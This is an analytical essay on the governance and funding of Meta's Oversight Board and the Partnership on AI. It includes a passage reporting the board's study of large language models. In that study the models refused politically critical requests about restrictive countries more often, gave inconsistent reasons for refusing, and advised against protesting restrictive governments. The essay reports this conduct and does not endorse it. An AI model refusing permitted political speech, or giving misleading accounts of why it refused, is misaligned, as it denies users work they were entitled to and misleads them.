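The board most recently extended its powers to cover account penalties. Losing an account deprives a user of far more than one post, and the board says such penalties have long frustrated people. In *What We're Working on Next*, Paolo Carozza (2026), one of the board's co-chairs, announced that it would begin with Meta's approach to permanently disabling accounts. He expected Meta to refer the first case itself in January 2026, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*, a brief news summary from Particle.news. Meta lists the review among its highlights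 in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), which gives little reason to think the board forced it on the company.

A referral also gives users less than a right of appeal would, because Meta chooses the question. The board calls the arrangement a pilot, so Meta can let it lapse. In the same report, Turner describes a case about a celebrity endorsement faked with AI as an expansion of the board's remit. The subject was new, but the case was still a dispute about a post, which the board could already review.

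Meta therefore consented to every extension for which there is evidence, and none of them meets the test for escape. The board may well have pressed for some of them in private, but it had to wait until Meta was willing.

### Trump, cross-check and Ukraine

In each of the three best-known episodes in the board's history, Meta itself brought the question to the board.

The first concerned Donald Trump, whose accounts Meta suspended after the attack on the Capitol. On 21 January 2021 Meta asked the board to review the decision. Users could not appeal decisions about whole accounts, so only Meta could refer the case. The board received 9,666 public comments on it, compared with 245 across all its cases in the second half of 2023. On 5 May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but criticised how Meta had reached it, and gave the company six months to decide what to do with the accounts. Meta later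 restored them.

Douek calls the ruling both politically deft and an abdication of duty. By settling nothing, the board avoided the anger that either answer would have caused, and it gave Meta no order to defy. In 2020 she had looked forward to the board's own *Marbury v. Madison*. She accepts that comparison here for the unflattering reason that the Supreme Court also protected itself in *Marbury* by finding that it could not act in the case before it. A more generous reading is that the board returned to Meta the kind of decision that Meta had created it partly to avoid making. The ruling also led to a lasting change, as Meta introduced a policy for emergencies in August 2022 after the board recommended one.

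The second episode concerned cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for days during this review, and sometimes for months when there was a backlog. Meta had misled the board about the programme, and the board learned its real scale only after a leak by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Meta asked the board for advice on cross-check in September 2021, and in October the board publicly rebuked the company for not being open about it.

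The board's power to ask questions is weak in such a situation. Meta can withhold information that it decides the board does not reasonably need, and the board cannot challenge that decision. Meta fully answered 86% of the board's questions in 2022, but full answers help only if the board knows what to ask.

In December 2022 the board published its opinion on cross-check, with 32 recommendations. The main one was to separate users who need protection on human rights grounds from those whom Meta protects for business reasons. Meta replied to each recommendation under a label. Of the first eleven, it marked two as "implementing fully", seven as "implementing in part" and two as "no further action". The partial label covers a wide range of answers:

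| What the board recommended | Meta's label | What Meta agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bring language and regional expertise into the extra reviews | Implementing fully | Staff cross-check decisions with such reviewers wherever possible |
| Publish the criteria for who receives extra review | Implementing in part | Describe the categories in more detail, but keep the specific criteria private |
| Require more than one employee to approve each new name | Implementing in part | Audit the lists every year and check quality, without committing to a second approver |
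| Let users apply for the protection | No further action | Nothing on applications, though it would explore nominations from civil society groups |

The inquiry did bring improvements. Meta told the board that for 90% of the tasks in its review queues in the first half of 2023, the time to a resolution had fallen by 96% compared with the previous half-year. The figure is Meta's own, but such a large cut in the delay the board had criticised is among the better evidence that its advice can matter.

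The third episode shows that Meta can withdraw a request to the board. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Meta asked the board how to moderate content during the war, including when to allow pictures of dead bodies. Meta had already decided to temporarily permit some calls for violence against Russian soldiers. In late April it withdrew the request, citing "ongoing safety and security concerns". The board said in May that it understood the concerns but was disappointed.

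Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's lawyers and security staff feared for employees and their families in Russia because the authorities there might treat anything the board said as Meta's own words. That fear was reasonable, since Russia had accused Meta of extremist activity and had a record of threatening technology companies' local staff. Platformer also points out that the danger existed before Meta asked for advice.

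After Meta withdrew the request, the board could still consider the war through user appeals, as it did that November when it ruled on the Ukrainian photograph. But an appeal concerns one post, while the request would have covered Meta's whole approach to the war. Meta decides whether to ask the board such broad questions, and can withdraw them before the board answers.

### What the figures include

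The board issued 45 decisions in about three years, up to 30 June 2023. The American Supreme Court, with nine members, gave full opinions in 60 cases in its 2021 term. Board members work part-time, which explains some of the difference, though Douek found that nearly every decision also missed the deadline in the bylaws. By December 2025 the total had passed 200, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, which means the board published more than 150 decisions in two and a half years. The pace may have risen partly because the board began issuing shorter summary decisions in June 2023.

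Even the larger number is tiny compared with the amount of content Meta moderates. In 2022 the board received about 3,500 appeals a day. In the last quarter of that year, Meta took action on more than 35 million pieces of content a day, or roughly 10,000 for every appeal.

The board regularly reports how often it overturns Meta's decisions, a rate that was 70% in its first year. It counts a decision as overturned even if Meta had already admitted the mistake. Finding such errors is useful, but it is closer to auditing than to overruling a decision Meta still defends, and the rate does not separate the two.

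Counts of the board's recommendations vary slightly. Platformer gave 317 in early December 2025, and Turner counts 326 that Meta had answered by the end of that month. The board's five-year report says Meta has implemented 75% of "more than 300", but it doesn't say whether that includes partial implementation. If it does, a reply like the one about a second approver could count as a success. The board says its own data team tracks implementation and Meta has to supply proof, which makes the figure more credible than one based only on Meta's labels.

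Those labels have sometimes overstated Meta's response. In the breast cancer case, Meta said it was committed to action when it had only pointed to things it was already doing. After Douek criticised this in 2021, Meta added a separate category for work already under way. It later claimed to be fully implementing a recommendation to spend more on digital literacy, based on a promise to continue its existing programmes. Percentages also do not reflect importance, because a translated rulebook counts as much as an investigation into the attack on the Capitol.

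### Douek's criticism and the board's answer

Early critics expected Meta to capture the board, and Douek thinks the first few years proved them largely wrong. The mootness ruling and the public rebuke over cross-check are hard to explain if Meta controlled the board. She instead criticizes how the board has used its independence. It writes its decisions like a court's, with findings, sources of authority and the same order of argument each time, and it tends to assume that clearer rules, fuller notices and more appeals will improve moderation. It tracks whether Meta follows its advice but seldom checks whether anyone benefits.

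She also argues that the board avoids the hardest questions, and gives examples besides Trump. In July 2022 Meta asked the board whether to keep removing false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later the board told Meta to keep the policy for now and to reassess each of the 80 banned claims itself. When users challenged the rules on nudity, the board told Meta to define criteria that respected human rights, work Meta might have expected the board to do.

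She attributes this to the board's need to satisfy both the public and Meta. It has to look tough to keep the public's respect, but if it is too tough, Meta may ignore it, and nobody can compel the company to listen. She compares the board to courts under authoritarian governments, which may have real independence as long as they avoid matters the ruler cares about. One board member similarly said that "if we play too hardball, they may shut us out entirely".

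That remark is good evidence that members think about Meta's reaction, and to that extent Meta's continuing control shapes decisions it takes no part in. It is weaker evidence about any particular ruling. A divided board might also send a question back to Meta because that was the only outcome most members could accept. The summaries of minority views are brief and unsigned, so it is difficult to tell which reason applied.

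The board replies to some of this in its five-year report, saying that Meta has kept both of its main promises, to obey rulings on individual posts and to answer recommendations publicly. Even Douek's account contains no case of Meta defying a ruling on a post, but she notes that neither Meta nor the board had published how widely Meta applies those rulings to identical posts.

The report also contains the sort of evidence about effects that Douek had found missing. After Meta agreed to allow the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also relaxed its treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. The board's data team then found that, among posts seen over 50,000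 times, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5%. Another recommendation led Meta to offer people a short lesson instead of a penalty for a first minor offence. Nearly 3 million users began the lesson in the first three months of 2025, and most finished it.

These numbers support the claim that the board has changed what people can say on Meta's platforms. But people also use such words more during protests and wars, so it is unclear how much of each increase came from the new policy. Whether the extra posts are a benefit depends on what one thinks moderation is for, and Douek's objection that the board has never explained its view on this still applies.

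The board's claim to reason consistently is weaker, given the rulings on warning screens. The report acknowledges that applying duties written for governments to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". Douek's survey ended in mid-2023, so it covers fewer than a quarter of the decisions published by the end of 2025. Her criticism of the early reasoning is convincing, but it may not apply to the later decisions.

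Helfer and Land (2023) argue in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* that critics are wrong to compare the board to a domestic court, because it more closely resembles an international human rights tribunal. Klonick, who had watched Meta's staff build the board, reluctantly gave it a C when Platformer asked her for a grade in 2025. She credited it with giving campaigners and governments an open channel to Meta; previously, they had needed to know somebody at the company.

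Carozza has conceded part of Douek's argument. He told Platformer he had never liked the comparison with a court, because it led the board to wait for cases and say little about Meta's conduct between them. "I think that has constrained us," he said. The board can speak outside its cases, and did so in March 2022, when it announced that it was watching how Meta responded to the invasion of Ukraine. Its usual reserve therefore looks more like a habit inherited from Feldman's and Zuckerberg's original idea than a rule Meta enforces. But Meta's control also encourages that reserve, because staying quiet helps the board avoid quarrels with the company that pays for it.

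## Meta's Oversight Board since 2025: money, consultation and work beyond Meta

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its hate speech rules, including some that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. It also stopped searching for many kinds of rule-breaking posts, removing them only if a user reported them. Meta did not consult the Oversight Board beforehand. Zuckerberg reportedly led the push himself after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Critics recalled his statement that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech on its own, and they asked what the board was now for, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* reported.

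Meta broke none of the board's rules by acting alone, since it is free to rewrite its content policies. The board can overrule a policy in a particular case, as it did for the Navalny supporter, but Meta can replace all of its policies without first showing the board a draft.

A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others wrote to the members urging them to resign together. They wrote that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", as quoted in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The board carried on. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the board, later made what amounts to the case for staying. He said on a podcast with two other legal scholars that the board sees Meta's operations only through a keyhole, but that everyone else outside the company sees less (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026, *Is Meta's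 Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*).

The board responded to Meta's changes through its cases, and in April 2025 it criticised the company for making them "hastily" and for not disclosing "what, if any, prior human rights due diligence" it had carried out, as quoted in the Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*. Others thought the board was too gentle. Platformer wrote in a headline that it had given Meta "a pass on anti-trans posts", and suggested that the board's independence might be waning along with its influence.

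Meta kept its replacement for fact-checking, Community Notes, in which users write and rate short notes that add context to posts, and prepared to extend it. In March 2026 the news site Tech Policy Press reported that the board saw human rights risks in a global rollout. *Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (FinanzNachrichten.de, 2026) reported that by September Meta was planning a test in 16 Latin American countries, and that the board was warning against the loss of independent fact-checkers while accepting that the notes had advantages for free expression. The board may have slowed Meta down, since a regional test is more cautious than a worldwide launch, but Meta may have planned to proceed in stages anyway.

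### What Meta has paid

The board's budget was shrinking at the same time. Early in 2026 Meta told members that it might stop funding the board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

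In Meta's public report of March 2026, Turner called the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight". The praise may have been sincere. Klonick said in the podcast that senior people at Meta who had once tried to kill the board now supported it, because it did difficult thinking that the policy staff would otherwise have to do. But the people who find the board useful may not set its budget, and Nick Clegg, one of its main champions among the executives, left Meta in 2025. Platformer linked the talk of ending the funding to Meta's spending on AI infrastructure and its move towards automated moderation, so the cuts may not have been a punishment for the board's decisions.

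On 28 May 2026 the board announced that Meta had promised enough money to keep it running through 2028. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, called the money a "top-up" to the irrevocable trust and said that Meta would keep referring cases and answering recommendations. He gave no amount, and both Reuters (2026) and Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reported that the board had not disclosed one. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives a figure of $13 million and credits it to Reuters. The figure may come from a different version of the Reuters story, but it is less certain than the earlier amounts.

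| When | What Meta promised | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A first grant, meant to last about six years | $130 million |
| 2022 | A second contribution | $150 million |
| 2024 | Yearly funding for the next three years | At least $30 million a year |
| May 2026 | Enough to operate through 2028 | Undisclosed by the board; $13 million according to MediaPost |

These figures are hard to reconcile. The first two add up to $280 million, and Engadget reported in April 2026 that the board had received "more than $280 million" in all. But three years at $30 million would add another $90 million. Either Meta counted some of the 2022 money towards the later pledge, or much of that pledge was still unpaid, or Engadget's total was only a rough minimum.

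No one outside seems to know the current budget either. If Meta made a significant cut in 2026 and still kept its 2024 promise, it must have been paying well above $30 million a year before the cut. At $30 million a year, $13 million would cover a little over five months. It would cover a full year only if the board spent less than half as much.

The small sum makes more sense as the last part of a longer plan, since the three-year pledge would run out in 2027 and leave 2028 to pay for. Engadget reported in April that Meta had set aside a smaller amount for 2028 and had handed over only half of it while the two sides discussed the board's future. A Meta spokesperson said then that the company had already committed to funding the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed". The May announcement may therefore have mainly confirmed an existing promise.

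### What an irrevocable trust protects

Meta cannot take back money it has put in the trust, so it cannot punish the board for a ruling by withdrawing those funds. When the balance runs low, however, Meta can decline to add more without giving a reason. The board is therefore best protected just after a payment, and its protection weakens as the trust spends the money. Members may serve for up to nine years, which is longer than the first grant was meant to last, so anyone who served the full nine years could expect at least one funding renewal. The need to renew is a constant cause in Stinchcombe's sense, because each renewal brings back Meta's influence.

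The endowment that Facebook decided against would have removed that need. To produce $30 million a year at a 4% payout, an endowment would have to hold $750 million, more than two and a half times the $280 million from the first two contributions. Facebook's reluctance to commit so much is understandable, but it means the board's future has always depended on Meta continuing to want a board. Douek argues that the board's rulings likewise have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

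The board has criticised Meta bluntly despite the uncertainty. *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026) reports its criticism from September 2026, less than four months after the top-up. The board also ordered Meta to take down a fake video of a local British politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Members were freer to be blunt because Meta had by then promised money through 2028. Their willingness to criticise Meta will be better tested when that money is nearly gone and the next payment is under discussion.

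### The bid to work with AI companies

Other paying companies would make the board less dependent on Meta, which has long encouraged it to seek other funding. Its members became interested in generative AI companies, whose chatbots and image tools were raising questions much like those the board already handled. In December 2025 Carozza told Engadget that the board had held "really preliminary" discussions with AI companies, which he would not name. A person familiar with the board said that some of these companies had privately signaled that they were open to the idea.

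To work for another company, the board would have to change its governing documents, which requires Meta's agreement. The board raised the matter with Meta in the autumn of 2025. In April 2026 Engadget reported that Meta's officials had still not indicated whether the company would agree, and that top executives would probably have to approve the decision.

Meta had a plausible reason to hesitate. Its executives once promoted the idea of the board working for other social media platforms, but Meta now competes fiercely with the leading AI companies. Its staff have also briefed board members on the inner workings of its moderation systems for more than five years, so a member who advised a rival would have to keep each company's secrets from the other. Careful confidentiality rules might solve that problem, but Meta would still have a commercial reason to prefer that its rivals go without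 the board's help.

The documents stay as they are until Meta consents to a change, so it never needed to refuse outright. The bylaws' ban on unreasonable refusals would have helped the board little, since a fear of leaking trade secrets is hard to dismiss. Most of the board's founding terms have lasted without an open attempt to change them, so it is hard to say why they have lasted. In this case, the board asked for a wider remit and a second source of money and did not get them. This is the clearest evidence in the board's history that Meta's control, rather than habit or agreement, can keep a founding term in force, though it rests mainly on Engadget's unnamed source. On the record, the board said only that it was in "meaningful discussions with Meta regarding its future".

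Neither side has announced an agreement since. In late May Tolomia still described Meta's consent as an open question. In a funding announcement that day, Carozza said the board would share its lessons with AI developers. Sharing them needs no amendment and brings in no fees. In July Engadget noted that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board. Platformer had earlier mentioned the more drastic option of breaking with Meta and having the board's trust create a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. But Meta has a say in changes to the trust agreement too.

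Meta's consent might not be enough for the board to work with other companies. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino recalled approaching people he knew at other technology companies and having "one door slammed in our face after another". They saw the board as under Meta's control, worried about confidentiality and expected Meta to get the credit for anything the board did well. Yoshino was surprised by another obstacle. Because the board publishes all its decisions, other companies could learn from its work without paying, and some cheerfully told him that they did. People at TikTok, YouTube and elsewhere had told Klonick that their companies had considered creating their own boards but felt no need to, because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's.

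Membership fees work best against the problem of free use that Pierson describes if companies agree to share the cost before the work begins. Fees are much harder to collect once a single company is paying and the results are public. Yoshino accepts this, and said that if the board were starting today, "it would not be solely Meta-funded". He would have all the platforms pay from the outset, but would still want more than one body, so that none held too much power.

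His account suggests that two of the explanations for lasting terms apply at once. Meta's veto prevents the board from taking on other companies, and the way Meta founded the board gives those companies reasons to stay away even without the veto. Nobody has to enforce the second obstacle. AI companies have reportedly shown interest in private, which suggests that this obstacle may be weaker outside social media, but that interest doesn't commit them to anything, and none of them has yet offered money.

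### The Appeals Centre Europe

Meta has previously let the trust support work beyond Meta's platforms. It readily agreed to amend the governing documents so that the trust could fund the Appeals Centre Europe, which Thomas Hughes left the board's staff to run.

The Appeals Centre depends on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The act lets users take disputes over moderation decisions to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Ireland's media regulator certified the centre in 2024, and it began with disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. This meant it could hear complaints about Meta's competitors from the start, which the Oversight Board has never been able to do. Those competitors did not have to volunteer, because the act obliges platforms to engage with certified bodies in good faith.

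The law also solves the funding problem that Yoshino described. A certified body may charge platforms for handling disputes, while users pay little or nothing. A platform cannot avoid the fees by reading someone else's published decisions, since each dispute concerns a particular user's post or account. The trust's money helped start the centre, but fees give it income that Meta cannot cut off by itself.

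The centre is weaker than the board in one respect, because the act does not allow certified bodies to impose a binding settlement. A platform that has engaged in good faith may still decline to follow the result. The board can give orders, but only to one company and only for as long as that company wishes. The centre can advise several companies that did not choose it.

The centre does not count as an escape from Meta's terms, because Meta agreed to the change and the new body left the board's own remit and funding unchanged. It is closer to what Mahoney and Thelen call layering. Meta probably had little to lose by agreeing, because European users could take their disputes to certified bodies whether or not the trust supported one. The centre's work also did not involve advising Meta's rivals on competing products.

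### Research that needs no permission

In July 2026, while its request to Meta remained unanswered, the Oversight Board addressed AI companies another way by publishing *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It was the board's first research on a subject not directly related to social media moderation. Nicolas Suzor, an original board member, led the work with two staff members.

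The board tested ten commercial models, including models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked each model to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders, then compared the responses about countries that tolerate political criticism with those about countries that restrict it, using ratings from the campaign group Freedom House. The researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address, through standard commercial services running mainly in the United States. Neither country forbids such criticism, so the law where the user or the computers were would not explain a refusal.

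On average, the models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% about restrictive ones. Some of their explanations were inconsistent. A model might claim a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, then write the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a protest flyer about the king of Thailand, citing Thai laws against insulting the monarchy.

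The board also asked the models whether people should support or protest against particular governments. The models declined to give an opinion about equally often for permissive and restrictive countries. When they gave one, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. They often justified advice against protesting by citing danger or legal risk, not by praising the government.

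Carozza told Engadget that the results amounted to "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". A model might also refuse because it has learned to avoid putting people in danger. A flyer for a protest against the Thai king is presumably meant for use in Thailand, where it could get someone arrested. The board says that it cannot identify the cause, that it used a small number of prompts and that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable evidence. Some of the models were also no longer new. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, one of those quoted in the study, in May 2025. Still, the difference in refusals is large enough that the companies should explain it.

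In its study of AI models, the Oversight Board asked AI companies to disclose how they respond to government demands, tell users when a legal restriction has influenced an answer, and check their models for learned censorship. Meta must respond publicly to the board's recommendations in a case, but the board has no formal means of influencing the other companies whose models it tested, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

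Meta had no role in the research, according to the board, although one of Meta's models was among the ten. The irrevocable trust probably helped, since it protects the board's choice of subjects as well as its rulings. Even if Meta had disliked the study, it could not have taken the money back. There is no sign that Meta did dislike it, but if it did, it could take the study into account when the funding next comes up for renewal. The board has changed its agenda, but its powers are the same and it still depends on Meta for money.

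Two more projects follow the same pattern. The Oversight Board's *Governing Chatbots for 13 - 17 Year Olds* (2026) describes a white paper on chatbots for teenagers that the board began work on in May 2026. On 1 October, the board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced guidance for the whole industry on using language models to moderate content. The guidance will draw on early, confidential access to the system that Meta has begun to use for this purpose. Meta is evidently willing to let the board base public advice on this access, perhaps because its rivals will learn only what everyone else can read. But the access also gives Meta influence over the project, since Meta can decide how much the board sees and few outsiders have a comparable view of such a system.

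### What members tell AI companies to build

Board members have also written articles urging AI companies to accept outside oversight, including Carozza and Nossel (2025), *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. Suzanne Nossel then argued that the "constitution" Anthropic had written for its model Claude needed the kind of oversight that the board provides for Meta, and she returned to the subject in Nossel (2026), *Tying Tech to the Mast*. On 1 October 2026 the whole board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). According to a news flash from Sina Finance, *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter said that an oversight body must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees.

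The most detailed proposal, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), calls for bodies that decide specific questions and publish reasoned opinions on whether a company has lived up to its stated values. Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer, is also a member of the Oversight Board.

| What Yoshino and Lemos ask for | The Oversight Board's record |
|---|---|
| Irrevocable funding | Meta cannot take back what it has paid, but it may pay nothing after 2028 |
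| Fixed terms, with removal only for cause | Members serve three-year terms, and trustees can remove them only for breaching the code of conduct |
| Control over its own membership | The board proposes new members, but managers whom Meta selected can reject them |
| Members from many regions and cultures | The 20 members come from around the world |
| Standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience | Human rights law qualifies, but Meta rewrote its own hate speech rules in January 2025 |
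| Published, reasoned decisions | The board publishes its reasons, with only brief and unsigned accounts of minority views |
| A defined remit that can adapt, and a duty to act | Meta decides which kinds of decision users may appeal, and the board chooses its own cases |
| A clear line between binding rulings and advice, with public responses to both | Meta obeys rulings on individual posts and must answer recommendations within 60 days |

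The board does best on the last condition. Yoshino's example is a video of a speech in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. Meta had left it up and had an arguable case for doing so. When the board ordered its removal in June 2023, members feared that Hun Sen might block Facebook or shut down the country's internet, but Meta complied. A ruling that threatens the company's business in a whole country tests the promise much better than one that corrects an obvious mistake.

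Yoshino and Lemos include an adaptable remit among their conditions, but they do not say who should be able to change it. They also ask for irrevocable funding without saying how many years it should cover or what should happen when it runs out. An AI company could therefore meet nearly all the conditions while keeping a veto over the charter and the option of letting the funding lapse, the two powers that have mattered most to the Oversight Board since 2025. Yoshino and Lemos do object to a similar problem at Anthropic, where shareholders can override the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the company's directors.

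Much of the list also describes features that Facebook gave the board in 2019. The members may recommend these features because experience has shown that they work, but people are also more likely to join a board whose design they approve of. Yoshino said that during his many interviews for a seat he kept asking whether the board's rulings were binding, because he did not want to be "some kind of heat shield for Meta". He joined after hearing that they were. His is a rare first-hand account of self-selection, though only from someone who accepted. He has since come to think that the board's recommendations have had more effect than its rulings.

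Critics have long worried that a private board might persuade legislators that they need not act. Yoshino replied in the podcast that he had seen no evidence of this, and that the board had not slowed the Digital Services Act. That European law passed and gave the Appeals Centre its powers. But its passage does not show whether other laws would have passed sooner or gone further without the board.

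The members have an interest in the argument, because they would gain influence, and perhaps a future after 2028, if AI companies hired the board or copied it. Nossel denied that she was pitching the board to Anthropic, though she told Engadget that members were "very interested in what our experience can bring". Because of this interest, the members' concessions are more persuasive than their praise. A founding member, writing for Just Security, counted the board's origin in Meta among its flaws while presenting it as one layer of a wider system of oversight. Yoshino's remark about funding goes further, implying that an AI company that wants a board for the whole industry should not start by paying for one alone.

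## The Partnership on AI: from company consortium to mixed membership

The AI industry had tried joint funding years before Yoshino recommended it. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Apple joined as a founding member the following January. The partnership's aims were to "study and formulate best practices on AI technologies", improve public understanding and offer an open platform for discussion, according to a news report in the Centre for Internet and Society's *22 companies join Partnership on AI*. The founders gave it no power to decide cases or bind its members.

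The founders gave the Partnership on AI eight tenets, which its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) still lists. Members would try to benefit as many people as possible, listen to the public, support open research on the ethical, social, economic and legal effects of AI, and address AI's challenges while maximising its benefits. They agreed that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people, that people should be able to understand how AI systems work, and that AI scientists and engineers should trust one another. They also promised business its own representation. In this short form, the tenets set no limits on what a company may build or sell.

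The first programme of work followed in May 2017. It had seven "thematic pillars", including safety, transparency, collaboration between people and AI, and the effects of AI on jobs and on society, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*.

### Half the board, then a third

The partnership's founders sit on the board they created, whereas Meta has no seat on the Oversight Board. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. At first there were six of each, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in one seat.

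Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among the first outside directors. He worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. One of the six seats meant to balance the companies therefore went to a laboratory that later became one of the field's largest companies.

About five years after the founding, the board changed its bylaws. The Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced that the board would grow to 18 directors over three years and that company seats would no longer be limited to the founders. By 2025 the board had reached that size. The Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists nine directors from companies and nine from elsewhere, if OpenAI now counts as a company and the BBC as a public body. Six of the nine company directors came from the founding funders,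 and the others from Capital One, Intel and OpenAI. The founders had kept all six of their seats, but their share of the board had fallen from a half to a third.

If the directors decide by simple majority, six founders voting together can block any proposal on a board of 12. On a board of 18 they need three more votes, and the other companies have exactly three.

The founders could not undo this change alone, so it meets part of the test for escape. But they probably wanted it, since they held about half the votes and could presumably have stopped it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then chair, also said he was excited about it, though such praise is weak evidence. The summary of the bylaws on the partnership's website does not explain who must approve an amendment, but the Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its American tax return for 2024, states that the public can obtain the governing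 documents on request.

Founding companies have tended to keep their seats when their directors leave. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft joined the board in 2024 as Horvitz left. Three new directors joined in August 2025. Helen King of DeepMind replaced another DeepMind director, Roslyn Docktor of IBM replaced Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, and the third was Christina Colclough, an advocate for workers. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names King and Colclough as new directors but not Docktor, so it is unclear whether IBM still has a seat.

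Horvitz chaired the Partnership on AI until 2024, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him. Early in 2026 the Partnership appointed an outsider as chair, Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, with vice-chairs from Capital One and the nonprofit sector. Prem Natarajan, the vice-chair from Capital One, had previously been on the board while he worked for Amazon. The staff's two long-serving leaders have been Terah Lyons, the executive director until January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive since later that year.

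### From founders' grants to a mixed budget

The founders funded the partnership with multi-year grants. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a collection of the partnership's tax filings, shows how long that money lasted.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
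| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

In its first two years, the partnership recorded $17.7 million in revenue and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row and used $7.3 million of its reserves. Like the Oversight Board, it became more dependent on its funders as the early money ran down.

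Companies still provide most of the Partnership on AI's income, but perhaps only a little over half. Its annual report for 2024 lists revenue as 80% corporate, 14% philanthropic and 6% other. The same three percentages appear in the spending breakdown, so one set may be a misprint. For 2025 the Partnership reported 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy. If both years' figures are right, the corporate share fell sharply, though a single large foundation grant could explain that.

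The partnership's tax return also shows how much it depends on large donors, which American charities must report. The partnership received $33.3 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024. Some donors gave more than about $700,000 each, and the amounts above that threshold added up to $15.0 million, so these donors must have given close to half the total or more. The partnership does not have to name them publicly, and they may include foundations as well as companies.

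The partnership treats its main company funding as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular study and expect a say in it. A company can still give less the following year. If all the companies stopped giving and philanthropy kept covering 47% of a budget the size of 2024's, the partnership's reserves would last about 20 months. Companies can also take shared projects elsewhere, as Google and Microsoft did when they helped create the company-only Frontier Model Forum.

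### Many nonprofit members, fewer votes

Twenty-two organisations joined the Partnership on AI in May 2017, and only eight were companies. Digital Watch's *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives* reported that the others included UNICEF, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By the end of 2024 the partnership had 128 members, which it calls partners, in 16 countries. Its latest published count, in October 2025, was more than 140 in 17 countries. It announced five more in April 2026 and another 14 in September and October, which would make about 160 if nobody left.

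The annual report for 2025 lists 141 partners, of which only about two dozen are companies. Companies still have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because they hold half the board seats and the board approves new partners and the overall research programme. They also pay an annual contribution when they join.

The nonprofit members do not always want the same things either. They include civil liberties campaigners, but also Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and Software.org (a foundation set up by the software industry's trade association). Even if they all agreed, they could not outvote a company on its own products. Most of the partnership's advice is addressed to companies, and it has an effect only if they choose to follow it.

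As a safeguard against this influence, the partnership's directors do not decide what individual projects find or recommend. In October 2025 it also created a council of outside researchers to advise on the independence and quality of its work. But VentureBeat observed in 2020 that the partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well this safeguard works.

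### Ochigame and the bail algorithms

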